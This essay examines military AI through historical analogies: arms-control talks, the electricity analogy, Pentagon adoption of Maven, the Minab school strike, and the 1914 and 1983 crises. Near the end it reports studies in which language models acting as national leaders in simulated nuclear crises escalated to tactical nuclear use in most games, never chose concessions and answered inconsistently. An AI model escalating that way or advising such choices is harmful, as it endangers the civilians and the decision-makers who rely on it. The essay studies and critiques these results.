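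Most other governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons. A UN committee approved a resolution on the subject in November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution in the General Assembly that year, and China abstained. The United States neither opposed it nor abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a committee vote of 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, a year later. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, however.

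The aim of a conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 was a binding treaty. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

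*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night of negotiations. Supporters first proposed negotiating a binding protocol. To win over Russia and the United States, they then offered a text with "binding and non-binding elements". By about two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and both were removed by half past three. The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not decide its legal force. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but press agencies gave similar accounts of the result.

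Russia resists any commitment to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The United States prefers to let each country set its own controls under the existing laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But its definition covers only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody can stop once they have started, so a ban might not affect anything China plans to build.

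Nuclear arms control is also in poor condition. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) complained in September that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with China or Russia since the treaty expired. Kimball urged Trump and Xi to use their Washington summit that month to open talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems.

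### Promises that nobody can verify

The Biological Weapons Convention is a strong precedent for people who oppose limits on AI because nobody could verify them. The superpowers signed the treaty in April 1972, a month before the SALT agreements, and it had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its scientists could hide much of the work in laboratories that also had civilian purposes, and AI developers could hide military work the same way today.

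Some unverified agreements have worked, however. In May 1972 the American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other. They met every year to review complaints. Each navy could see how the other behaved, and neither wanted a collision. The new US–China channel for AI incidents could develop in the same way if officers and engineers use it regularly.

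These agreements differ largely in what a country could gain by cheating. A leader who secretly let a computer launch nuclear weapons would endanger his own country first, so a promise of human control over nuclear use may hold without inspectors. The promise would be weaker in a country that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack. Kimball wants to strengthen it with automatic "firebreaks" that stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation, regular reports by military officials, and independent audits. Reports would be the easiest to arrange. Audits of nuclear command systems would run into the problem Ding describes, because an auditor could learn how to disable the systems.

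A promise never to let a drone choose its own target would be much harder to keep. When jamming cuts the link to the operator, a drone that can finish the attack alone is far more useful than one that cannot. An army that was losing would be strongly tempted to switch on autonomous targeting, and its enemy would expect it to.

Governments could instead limit weapons they can count, such as large uncrewed warships or long-range attack drones. Inspectors could check such a limit at shipyards and factories, and China would not have to accept permanent inferiority in AI. Because the limit would not cover software, the competition would probably shift there, as it shifted to cruisers after 1922 and to warheads after 1972.

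## What does the spread of electricity suggest about military AI?

Comparisons with missiles, atomic bombs and battleships treat AI as a weapon or something close to one. People who see AI as a general-purpose technology usually compare it with electricity, which leads to different expectations. Electricity changed warfare a great deal, but this took decades, and much of the change had little to do with weapons.

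In *Engines of power* (2023), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind argue from the spread of electricity that general-purpose technologies can reinforce the lead of militaries that are already strong. In 2018, the political scientist Michael Horowitz had argued that AI might instead narrow the gaps between militaries.

### Ding and Dafoe's theory

The analogy starts from the economic history of electricity. Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the floor to suit the work. The dynamo dates from 1866, but American industry did not get most of the benefit until the 1920s.

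Ding and Dafoe expect armed forces to go through something similar. A general-purpose technology improves many military activities, and together these improvements matter more than any single weapon. It also raises the productivity of civilian industry, which can then make more and better arms. Both effects come late, because forces have to train people, buy matching equipment and reorganise.

Electricity had far more civilian uses than military ones, so civilian firms had most of the money, engineers and new ideas. The theory also predicts that a military able to draw on such firms can apply the technology to nearly everything it does, while one without them may manage only a few isolated successes. If the strongest militaries also have the strongest civilian industries, the technology will preserve the existing ranking of military power.

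### Electric rays and naval radio

Victorian writers mostly expected electricity to produce weapons that would win wars outright. In 1889 one publication described engines that would deliver electric shocks "of infinite variety" on the battlefield. The inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. In 1911 an American magazine described the wars of 1950, in which invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning.

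The electric rays never appeared, and armies and navies instead used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and the control of guns. On a dreadnought, electrical instruments passed the range to a central station, and one officer could fire all the heavy guns together. This system gave the battleships of the Anglo-German naval race much of their accuracy at long range. In the First World War, British listeners tracked German submarines by their radio signals, and many people considered this tracking the most important single factor in defeating the submarines.

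Experts were not much better than magazine writers at foreseeing this. An earlier draft of the paper, *Engines of Power* (2021), quotes Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and championed electricity at sea. In 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". But Nikola Tesla's forecast of remote-controlled war machines looks much more accurate now than it did for most of the twentieth century.

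The effect through industry is harder to isolate. According to the draft, electric motors supplied under 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Cheap power helped, but so did unlimited wartime orders, and some economists doubt that electrification raised productivity much.

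Ding and Dafoe date the delay by following two inventions through different services.

| Application | Introduced | First used in war | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–1905 | 1914 (Britain) |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–1918 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric gun firing at sea | Early 1870s (Britain) | 1914–1918 | About half the British battle fleet by 1914 |
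| Electric guns on land | 1950s (United States) | 1960s | 1960s (United States) |

The last row, on the minigun, is weak evidence of delay because earlier armies had no great need for a fast-firing machine gun with an electric motor. The other rows do show a lag, but its length varies widely. Radio at sea took 14 years to go from introduction to wide use, while electric gun firing took about four decades.

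The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about 15 years to integrate it fully. Senior officers held back its adoption because it let officials on land give orders to captains, who had commanded independently at sea. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and presidential orders to overcome their resistance.

Skilled people were scarce as well. Before the war, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army also first built its coastal forts around direct current while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Running separate systems became so expensive that the army eventually adopted the civilian standard.

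### Britain, Russia and Tannenberg

Ding and Dafoe test who benefits by comparing Britain with tsarist Russia, a first-rank power whose military strength seemed to be growing fast before 1914. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. It had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. When the war cut off these imports, Russian factories could not make the parts.

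The Russian military had tried hard to make up for this by paying for research, training scientists, subsidising companies and testing new equipment. It did well in a few areas, notably electric mines, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from its Mine School. Russian operators also jammed Japanese radio in 1904, the first demonstration of electronic warfare. But Russia had very few groups of specialists like the one at the Mine School.

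The weakness showed at Tannenberg, in East Prussia, in August 1914. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skill to encrypt their radio messages, so German commanders could learn the Russian marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. Ding and Dafoe cite an American signals general and a military historian who judged that the defeat was "largely due to an almost total lack of signal communication".

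That judgement probably overstates the importance of communications. Russian generals also coordinated badly and outran their supplies, and in the same weeks other Russian armies beat Austria-Hungary in Galicia. Tannenberg shows how badly poor communications could hurt an army, but it doesn't show that electrification decided the war in the east.

As evidence that the British military depended on civilian electricians, the *Supplementary Appendix* to the paper reports a search of more than 8,000 appeals against conscription in Middlesex, next to London, from 1916 to 1918. The word "electrical" appeared in the occupations of 58 men, "chemical" in 8, "steel" in 7 and "submarine" in none. These are raw counts, and most British steelworks and submarine yards were elsewhere, so the comparison proves little. Better evidence is that in 1917 the government exempted the electricians who kept factory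 motors running, whatever industry they worked in.

### What the submarine comparison rules out

Russia was poorer than Britain in many ways, so its trouble with electricity might have had nothing to do with its electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe use submarines to check this. Submarines were also new and disruptive, and the same countries adopted them in the same years, but they had one main use and almost no civilian market, so they were not a general-purpose technology. If Russia's problem was general backwardness or conservative officers, its submarines should have been as poor as its signals.

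Russia's submarines were considerably better. In 1912 Russia launched the world's first submarine minelayer, the *Krab*, and its best submarines matched foreign ones. In the Baltic, one Russian class sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, compared with 15 for British submarines over the whole war. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the Russian military could not handle any advanced technology.

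The comparison does not rule out other explanations. Submarines belonged to the navy, while the signals failure at Tannenberg was the army's, so the result could reflect a difference between the two services. A submarine force also needs only a small number of trained men, which a poor country can provide, while a mass army needs many for its telephones and radios. Low education and general poverty would then produce the same pattern that Ding and Dafoe attribute to a weak electrical industry.

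Russia also had far fewer submarines than Britain. The appendix lists 77 diesel-electric submarines for Britain in 1913 and 16 for Russia, though the published article lists 18 for Russia. The two technologies were not fully separate either, since Russia relied on Germany for submarine engines. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. Their explanation fits the evidence, but a comparison of two countries is not enough to establish it.

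### Why AI might narrow the gaps

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, agrees that AI is more like electricity than like a missile, but expects commercial technologies to spread between countries faster than purely military ones. Companies sell them abroad, and competitors copy the profitable ones. In the nineteenth century, merchants wanted faster shipping, so many countries built dense railway networks, and no army could keep an advantage in railways for long. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, had no civilian buyers and have proved unusually hard to copy.

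AI software is also easy to copy, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Horowitz therefore thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could become leaders or at least fast followers. If armed forces can use much the same algorithms as those companies, being first will bring only a short-lived advantage.

He also considered the opposite possibility, that early adopters would gain more and keep their lead longer. This could happen if the most important military AI has no civilian equivalent, as with software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even image recognition needs extra protection against enemy jamming and deception. Computing costs might also exclude all but the richest countries.

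Neither work gives a full forecast for each country, so some of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| | Ding and Dafoe | Horowitz, if civilian AI is enough | Horowitz, if militaries need their own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Keeps its lead if its forces stay close to civilian industry | Finds its lead hard to keep | Can gain by moving first, but has most to lose from slow reform |
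| China | Gains less if its forces have weak links to civilian firms | Closes the gap with the United States | Could gain an edge in Asia by using battle software sooner |
| Russia | Falls behind for lack of a strong civilian AI sector | Can follow advances made elsewhere | Competes with the other leading militaries |

The two sides agree more than the table suggests. Horowitz says that countries with the same equipment can get very different results. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but only Germany had worked out how to combine them in fast attacks. Ding and Dafoe likewise say that buying one dynamo does not count as adopting electricity. They disagree about whether a country with a weak AI industry can borrow enough from others to keep up.

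China's military gains from AI will depend mainly on how well its armed forces can use the country's civilian AI industry, which is second only to America's. Ding and Dafoe's evidence that links between the two are weak comes from a book published in 2013, long before Chinese firms produced anything like today's models. In a 2024 book on technology and great powers, which deals with whole economies, Ding concluded that the United States was better placed to spread AI because it had a wider base of software engineers.

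Reviewers raised some good objections in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. David Kang cited Ding's own figure that 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007 came from higher productivity, which counts against the view that China is bad at absorbing technology. Ding replied that China's productivity was still well below America's. Both points concern the civilian economy, so they don't show what the Chinese military can do with technology.

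### How fast have American forces taken up AI?

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from breakthroughs in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, in the early 2010s. They say that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not appear until around the 2050s. They criticise influential forecasts of ten to twenty years for confusing rapid technical progress with rapid adoption. But the date depends heavily on which part of electrification is used for comparison. The Royal Navy was using radio widely 26 years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the German air force after 50 years. At the same intervals, AI would be in wide use by the late 2030s in a military service that adopts it quickly and by the early 2060s in a slow one.

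Military use of AI began quickly, about five years after the breakthroughs, when the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. A year later, Horowitz wrote that no application of AI had yet really changed how militaries fight. By early 2026, American forces were using Maven on a large scale in the war with Iran.

Some military use of AI is now routine. By March 2026 every American combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as space, was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the Pentagon made it a permanent budget programme. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025 and roughly 80,000 a year later. The second figure assumes that the number kept doubling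 every six months, the rate given by Palantir, which builds the system.

However, people with Maven accounts may not use them regularly. According to a passage on the Ukrainian site Hvylya, a rear admiral said that Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had 13,000 accounts but only 2,500 people, about one in five, who logged in at least a few times a week.

Office tools spread even faster. GenAI.mil, a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025, when about 80,000 people in the department used AI. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using the portal "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). But a statement from the CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's AI office, says only that more than 1.6 million people "have used" the portal,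 which could include people who used it only once.

Growth then slowed. Fortune (2026) reports 1.7 million users at the end of August, in a workforce of about 3 million. The portal had gained over 200,000 users a month in its first half-year, but only about 100,000 in total over the next two months. Use may be levelling off at a little over half the workforce, though one summer is too short to tell.

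Maven's growth fits the prediction that AI's military effects will be broad. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Maven had replaced six to ten older data systems and was spreading into logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets. The Iran war had shown that planners needed a better way to match operations to the munitions they would have over the next 90 days. Using AI for this kind of routine planning may well be worth more than another kind of drone.

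There is much less evidence of better military performance. The most striking result comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. CSIS reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Maven may not account for the whole difference, because an exercise is easier than a war and sensors and communications had also improved over those twenty years. The result also measures how fast a unit handles targets, and provides little evidence about whether it chose the right ones or whether hitting them helped to win.

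The Pentagon's evidence that AI helps with office work is mostly anecdotal. Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, notes that nobody has shown whether the resulting work is any good. Analysts found a similar pattern in civilian firms, where AI saves some workers up to an hour a day but has raised productivity little or not at all. According to CSIS, government auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had not set concrete goals for its plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Maven is now a central part of that plan, and without such goals it is hard to say how much Maven has helped.

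Ding and Dafoe were therefore too pessimistic if they expected armed forces to be slow to start using AI. Maven reached every combatant command roughly 14 years after the deep-learning breakthroughs, about half the time radio took to spread through the Royal Navy. Their main claim, about the effect on military power, has not been refuted so far, but it is hard to refute before the 2050s. Good measurements showing faster repairs, fewer supply failures or better results in realistic exercises would count against it much sooner.

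All these figures are American, and China and Russia publish nothing comparable. The articles in which Chinese experts complained of poor data and testing are at least four years old. Russian drones that find their own targets show that a military with little civilian AI behind it can still adopt a particular use quickly in wartime. They may be a modern version of the tsar's submarines, a real success in one narrow field. Scharre (2026) takes the levelling view more seriously, arguing that cheap drones and AI are eroding America's old technological advantage.

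### Does software spread faster than wiring?

One objection to the electricity comparison is that AI could spread faster because installing software doesn't require new wiring. A company can send a new model to a million people overnight, and developers can update Maven's code in a day. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite some evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time to produce benefits than the last. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two reviewers of Ding's book, ask whether AI might drive its own spread by replacing the workers who would otherwise have to learn it.

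GenAI.mil supports the objection, but it also supports part of Ding and Dafoe's theory. Michael said it grew rapidly because staff already used such tools at home and only needed permission to use them at work, which means civilian industry had in effect trained them. The Pentagon also plans to adapt commercial models instead of building everything itself, much as the US Army gave up its own electrical standard for the civilian one.

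Secret work moves more slowly and does depend on physical equipment. The Pentagon cannot run it on a commercial cloud, so it needs separate, protected data centres. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and related infrastructure in 2027, and Michael worries about electricity shortages and local opposition to data centres. Defense One reports that a new product can still take 18 months to go from a public call for proposals to approval to run on military networks, even though choosing the supplier may now take only days.

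Data may be the larger obstacle. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it before they had such systems. By 2024 Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources, and someone had to connect each of them. A rival that copied the software would still have to connect its own sensors and records.

People and careers change slowly too. The US Navy developed the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Instead of buying an armed successor, the Navy chose a drone that would refuel its piloted jets. Horowitz attributes such choices partly to bureaucratic resistance. The captains who disliked radio resisted change in a similar way. Government agencies also struggle to find AI specialists who can judge what contractors offer, according to GAO's *Artificial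 Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, says the most successful units have changed how they work rather than simply automating old procedures. Economists found something similar in factories that adopted electricity.

The objection is stronger for spread between countries. Russia lost access to foreign transformers as soon as war began in 1914, but a military that has downloaded an open-weight model keeps it whatever the supplier's government decides, although it still needs chips and engineers. Russia would therefore be a good test of the two theories. If its forces come to use Chinese or other foreign models in supply, maintenance and intelligence as well as in drones, Horowitz's levelling scenario will look more likely. If they succeed only in drones, the tsarist precedent will look stronger.

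## Could automation bring about a crisis like those of 1914 or 1983?

Armed forces may need decades to get the full benefit of AI, but a faulty system can do harm as soon as it enters service. People who fear that automation could start or widen a war often point to two episodes. In the summer of 1914, a general war broke out in Europe just over five weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. In the autumn of 1983, Soviet officers were watching for signs of a nuclear attack that the United States was not planning.

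### Railway timetables in July 1914

An army in 1914 could fight at full strength only after it had mobilised, which meant calling up reservists and carrying them to the frontier by train. Staff officers had planned the train movements in detail beforehand. According to HistoryNet, no government wanted a likely enemy to mobilise first, because that enemy could then strike first.

A Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, but the crisis moved slowly until 23 July, when Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept an ultimatum. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia, which backed Serbia, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany planned to defeat Russia's ally France before the slower Russian army was ready, so each day of Russian mobilisation made the German plan less likely to work. On 31 July Germany gave Russia 12 hours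 to stop mobilising, and on 1 August it declared war on Russia.

Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that days mattered so much in 1914 because Europeans believed attackers would win quickly. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways in fact favoured defenders. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a proof that better guns help the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. His proof ignored how much harder it is to hit a man in a trench than a man crossing a field.

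Van Evera argues that a state's temptation to move first depends on how secretly it can mobilise or attack, how far this would shift the balance of forces, and how much valuable territory the shift would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, moving first gains nothing. A general who overestimates the power of the offensive will also overestimate how much territory he can win, and so will see a reason to move first when there is none.

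The British historian A. J. P. Taylor (1969), in *War by Timetable*, went further and wrote that railway timetables had "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen. But Ham notes in *War by train timetable* that moving trains were hard, though not impossible, to stop. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II withdrew an order for general mobilisation after a telegram from the German emperor, and reissued it the next day. On 1 August the German emperor wanted to send his whole army east and leave France alone. His chief of staff called this impossible, but the general who ran the railway section later wrote that he could have done it.

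Many historians emphasize what leaders wanted more than mobilization timetables. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls the thesis that timetables caused the war mistaken, though useful to Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis, and reports that historians now give more weight to German responsibility. Hamilton, in *War Planning 1914*, stresses how the small groups of leaders in each capital interpreted the threats they faced. A commentary from H-Diplo/ISSF adds that the danger of war also pushed governments to compromise, so they could never fully separate diplomacy from military pressure. The timetables probably shortened a crisis that leaders had already chosen to risk.

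### The Soviet war scare

In 1981 Soviet intelligence services went on alert for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, according to a CIA study by Fischer (1997). Under a programme called RYAN, they collected signs that an attack was coming. A catalogue from 1984–85 lists 292 such signs, some of them about activity in the White House parking lot, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

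The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, also ran a computer model named VRYAN. A 1990 report by PFIAB, a board that advised the American president on intelligence, says the model compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen dangerously far behind. It used more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. No one could check the weights against a real case, because there had never been a surprise nuclear attack. The reports from KGB officers were unreliable too. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for alarming details, his colleagues sent them in without believing them.

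On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error. The screen showed only five missiles, when a real first strike would probably have involved hundreds, and ground radars had picked up nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* states that Petrov did not inform his superiors, but he later said he told them the alarm was false.

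Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the steps leading to nuclear war. Miles (2021) recounts its scenario in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*: fighting that began in Yemen had spread until the Soviet Union took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* argues that Moscow saw the exercise as cover for a real countdown. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, and The Strategist puts their flight time to Moscow at five to six minutes, although their official range fell short of the city. The Conversation credits Leonard Perroots, an American general who chose not to respond to signs of a Soviet nuclear alert.

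Miles disputes this account in an earlier article, *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He found that RYAN was far from operational during Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. The catalogue of 292 indicators fits his view, since it dates from at least a year after the exercise. Fischer thinks the Soviet alert probably reflected real fear, and he may well be right, but it is much less certain that this fear brought anyone close to launching missiles in November 1983.

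The Soviet Union also prepared for an attack that might kill its leaders before they could respond. Perimeter, a semi-automatic system, entered service in 1985. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a deep bunker could fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Perimeter may have made a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. However, Moscow kept the system secret, so it could not deter the United States.

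### Why time matters

In both 1914 and 1983, leaders had little time and relied on ambiguous indicators. Having little time made the indicators harder to interpret, because waiting often brings independent evidence.

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm means there is about a 1% chance that missiles are coming. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, the same alarm means there is about a 91% chance. If a separate radar that also detects 99% of attacks then shows nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. But a ground radar can detect missiles only after they rise above the horizon, so a commander who has to decide at once must do so without this second reading.

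AI could help by quickly comparing readings from many sensors. A program that accounted for the sun's position might have caught the error of September 1983. But the checks would have to be independent, and two programs trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

AI may also be better at assessing some indicators than others. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested language models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East war, giving them only the information available at each moment. The models were generally more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics among several countries. Such a model might be better at noticing unusual train movements than at judging whether Washington meant to attack, which was RYAN's task.

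### A competition in speed

Scharre rejected the idea of an arms race in spending, but in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* he warned of a competition in speed. If one country automates its forces to react faster, its rival may feel obliged to do the same, even if the rival trusts machines less than its own officers. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond to enemy machines that made faster decisions "even if they're bad". Both forces might eventually act too fast for their own leaders to follow, which would make a war harder to limit or stop. In 2021 Scharre thought only a few tasks, such as defending ships against missiles, needed this speed.

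His comparison is with financial markets, where trading programs react to each other in milliseconds and sometimes cause a "flash crash". On 6 May 2010 a leading index of American shares fell by about 9%, then recovered most of its losses within the hour. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Regulators now require "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too fast.

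States have no regulator that can make them all pause. Stock exchanges also cancelled many of the worst trades of 6 May, but states cannot undo a missile strike. The tsar's withdrawal of his mobilisation order was a sort of circuit breaker, but it failed within a day, partly because Austria-Hungary kept attacking Serbia. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up could help in a crisis that lasts hours, but it would be much less useful if automated forces did most of the damage in minutes.

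### Maven and the Minab school

The 2026 war with Iran offers recent evidence on speed, although the United States and Israel started it deliberately. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces used Maven to help them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, though many crews were working at once. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in late November.

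On the first day, 28 February, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while the Arms Control Association puts it at more than 170 people. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from its investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but it had not done so by 26 November.

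How the error happened is fairly clear. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards but had been fenced off from it by 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's sources said senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

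AI's role in the strike on the Iranian school is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who thought the site was probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the day or two before the strike. Just Security reports that officials considered an AI error unlikely during the preliminary inquiry. But according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the unreleased Pentagon review reportedly lists reliance on Maven as one cause, along with old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and quotes retired general David Petraeus, who believes a person made the final decision.

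These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the database, and Maven may then have passed their mistake on to commanders who had little time to question it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. But more time might not have saved the school. The Decoder reports that Americans had reviewed the building several times over the years without updating the database. And in 1988, long before Maven, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner under pressure, killing 290 people.

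### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave as leaders in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

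Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of these a random accident built into the rules had raised a lesser choice to the maximum. Deadlines raised GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 meant tactical nuclear use and 1,000 meant all-out war. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline.

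This fits the idea that time pressure is dangerous, but the game's rules may explain much of it. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that was losing as the deadline approached therefore had little to gain from restraint. Deadlines also appeared only in certain scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios. The sample was only 21 games, and developers have since released newer models.

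A larger study found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22%.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so different models cannot explain the whole gap. Part of it comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision would produce it in nearly half of the games. Most of the rest probably comes from playing to win over many turns. The wording of the prompt also matters. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that eight models chose escalation in 10.7% of cases normally and in 28.6% when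 the prompt emphasised coercion.

Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices, so neither shows that AI is more warlike than human leaders. Inconsistency is a clearer problem. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions, but a leader who consults such a model once would not know whether asking again would produce a different answer.

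### Pressure to skip tests

Haste can also do damage long before a crisis, while engineers are still testing a system. The V-22 aircraft crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Its engineers knew what tests they needed for vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift, but they ran out of time and managers skipped most of the planned tests. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could, according to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*.

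AI makes failures harder to prevent because engineers may not know which conditions will cause them. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, judged deep neural networks immature in reliability and doubted that existing methods could verify them. The technology has improved greatly since then, but it still behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, which are common in war.

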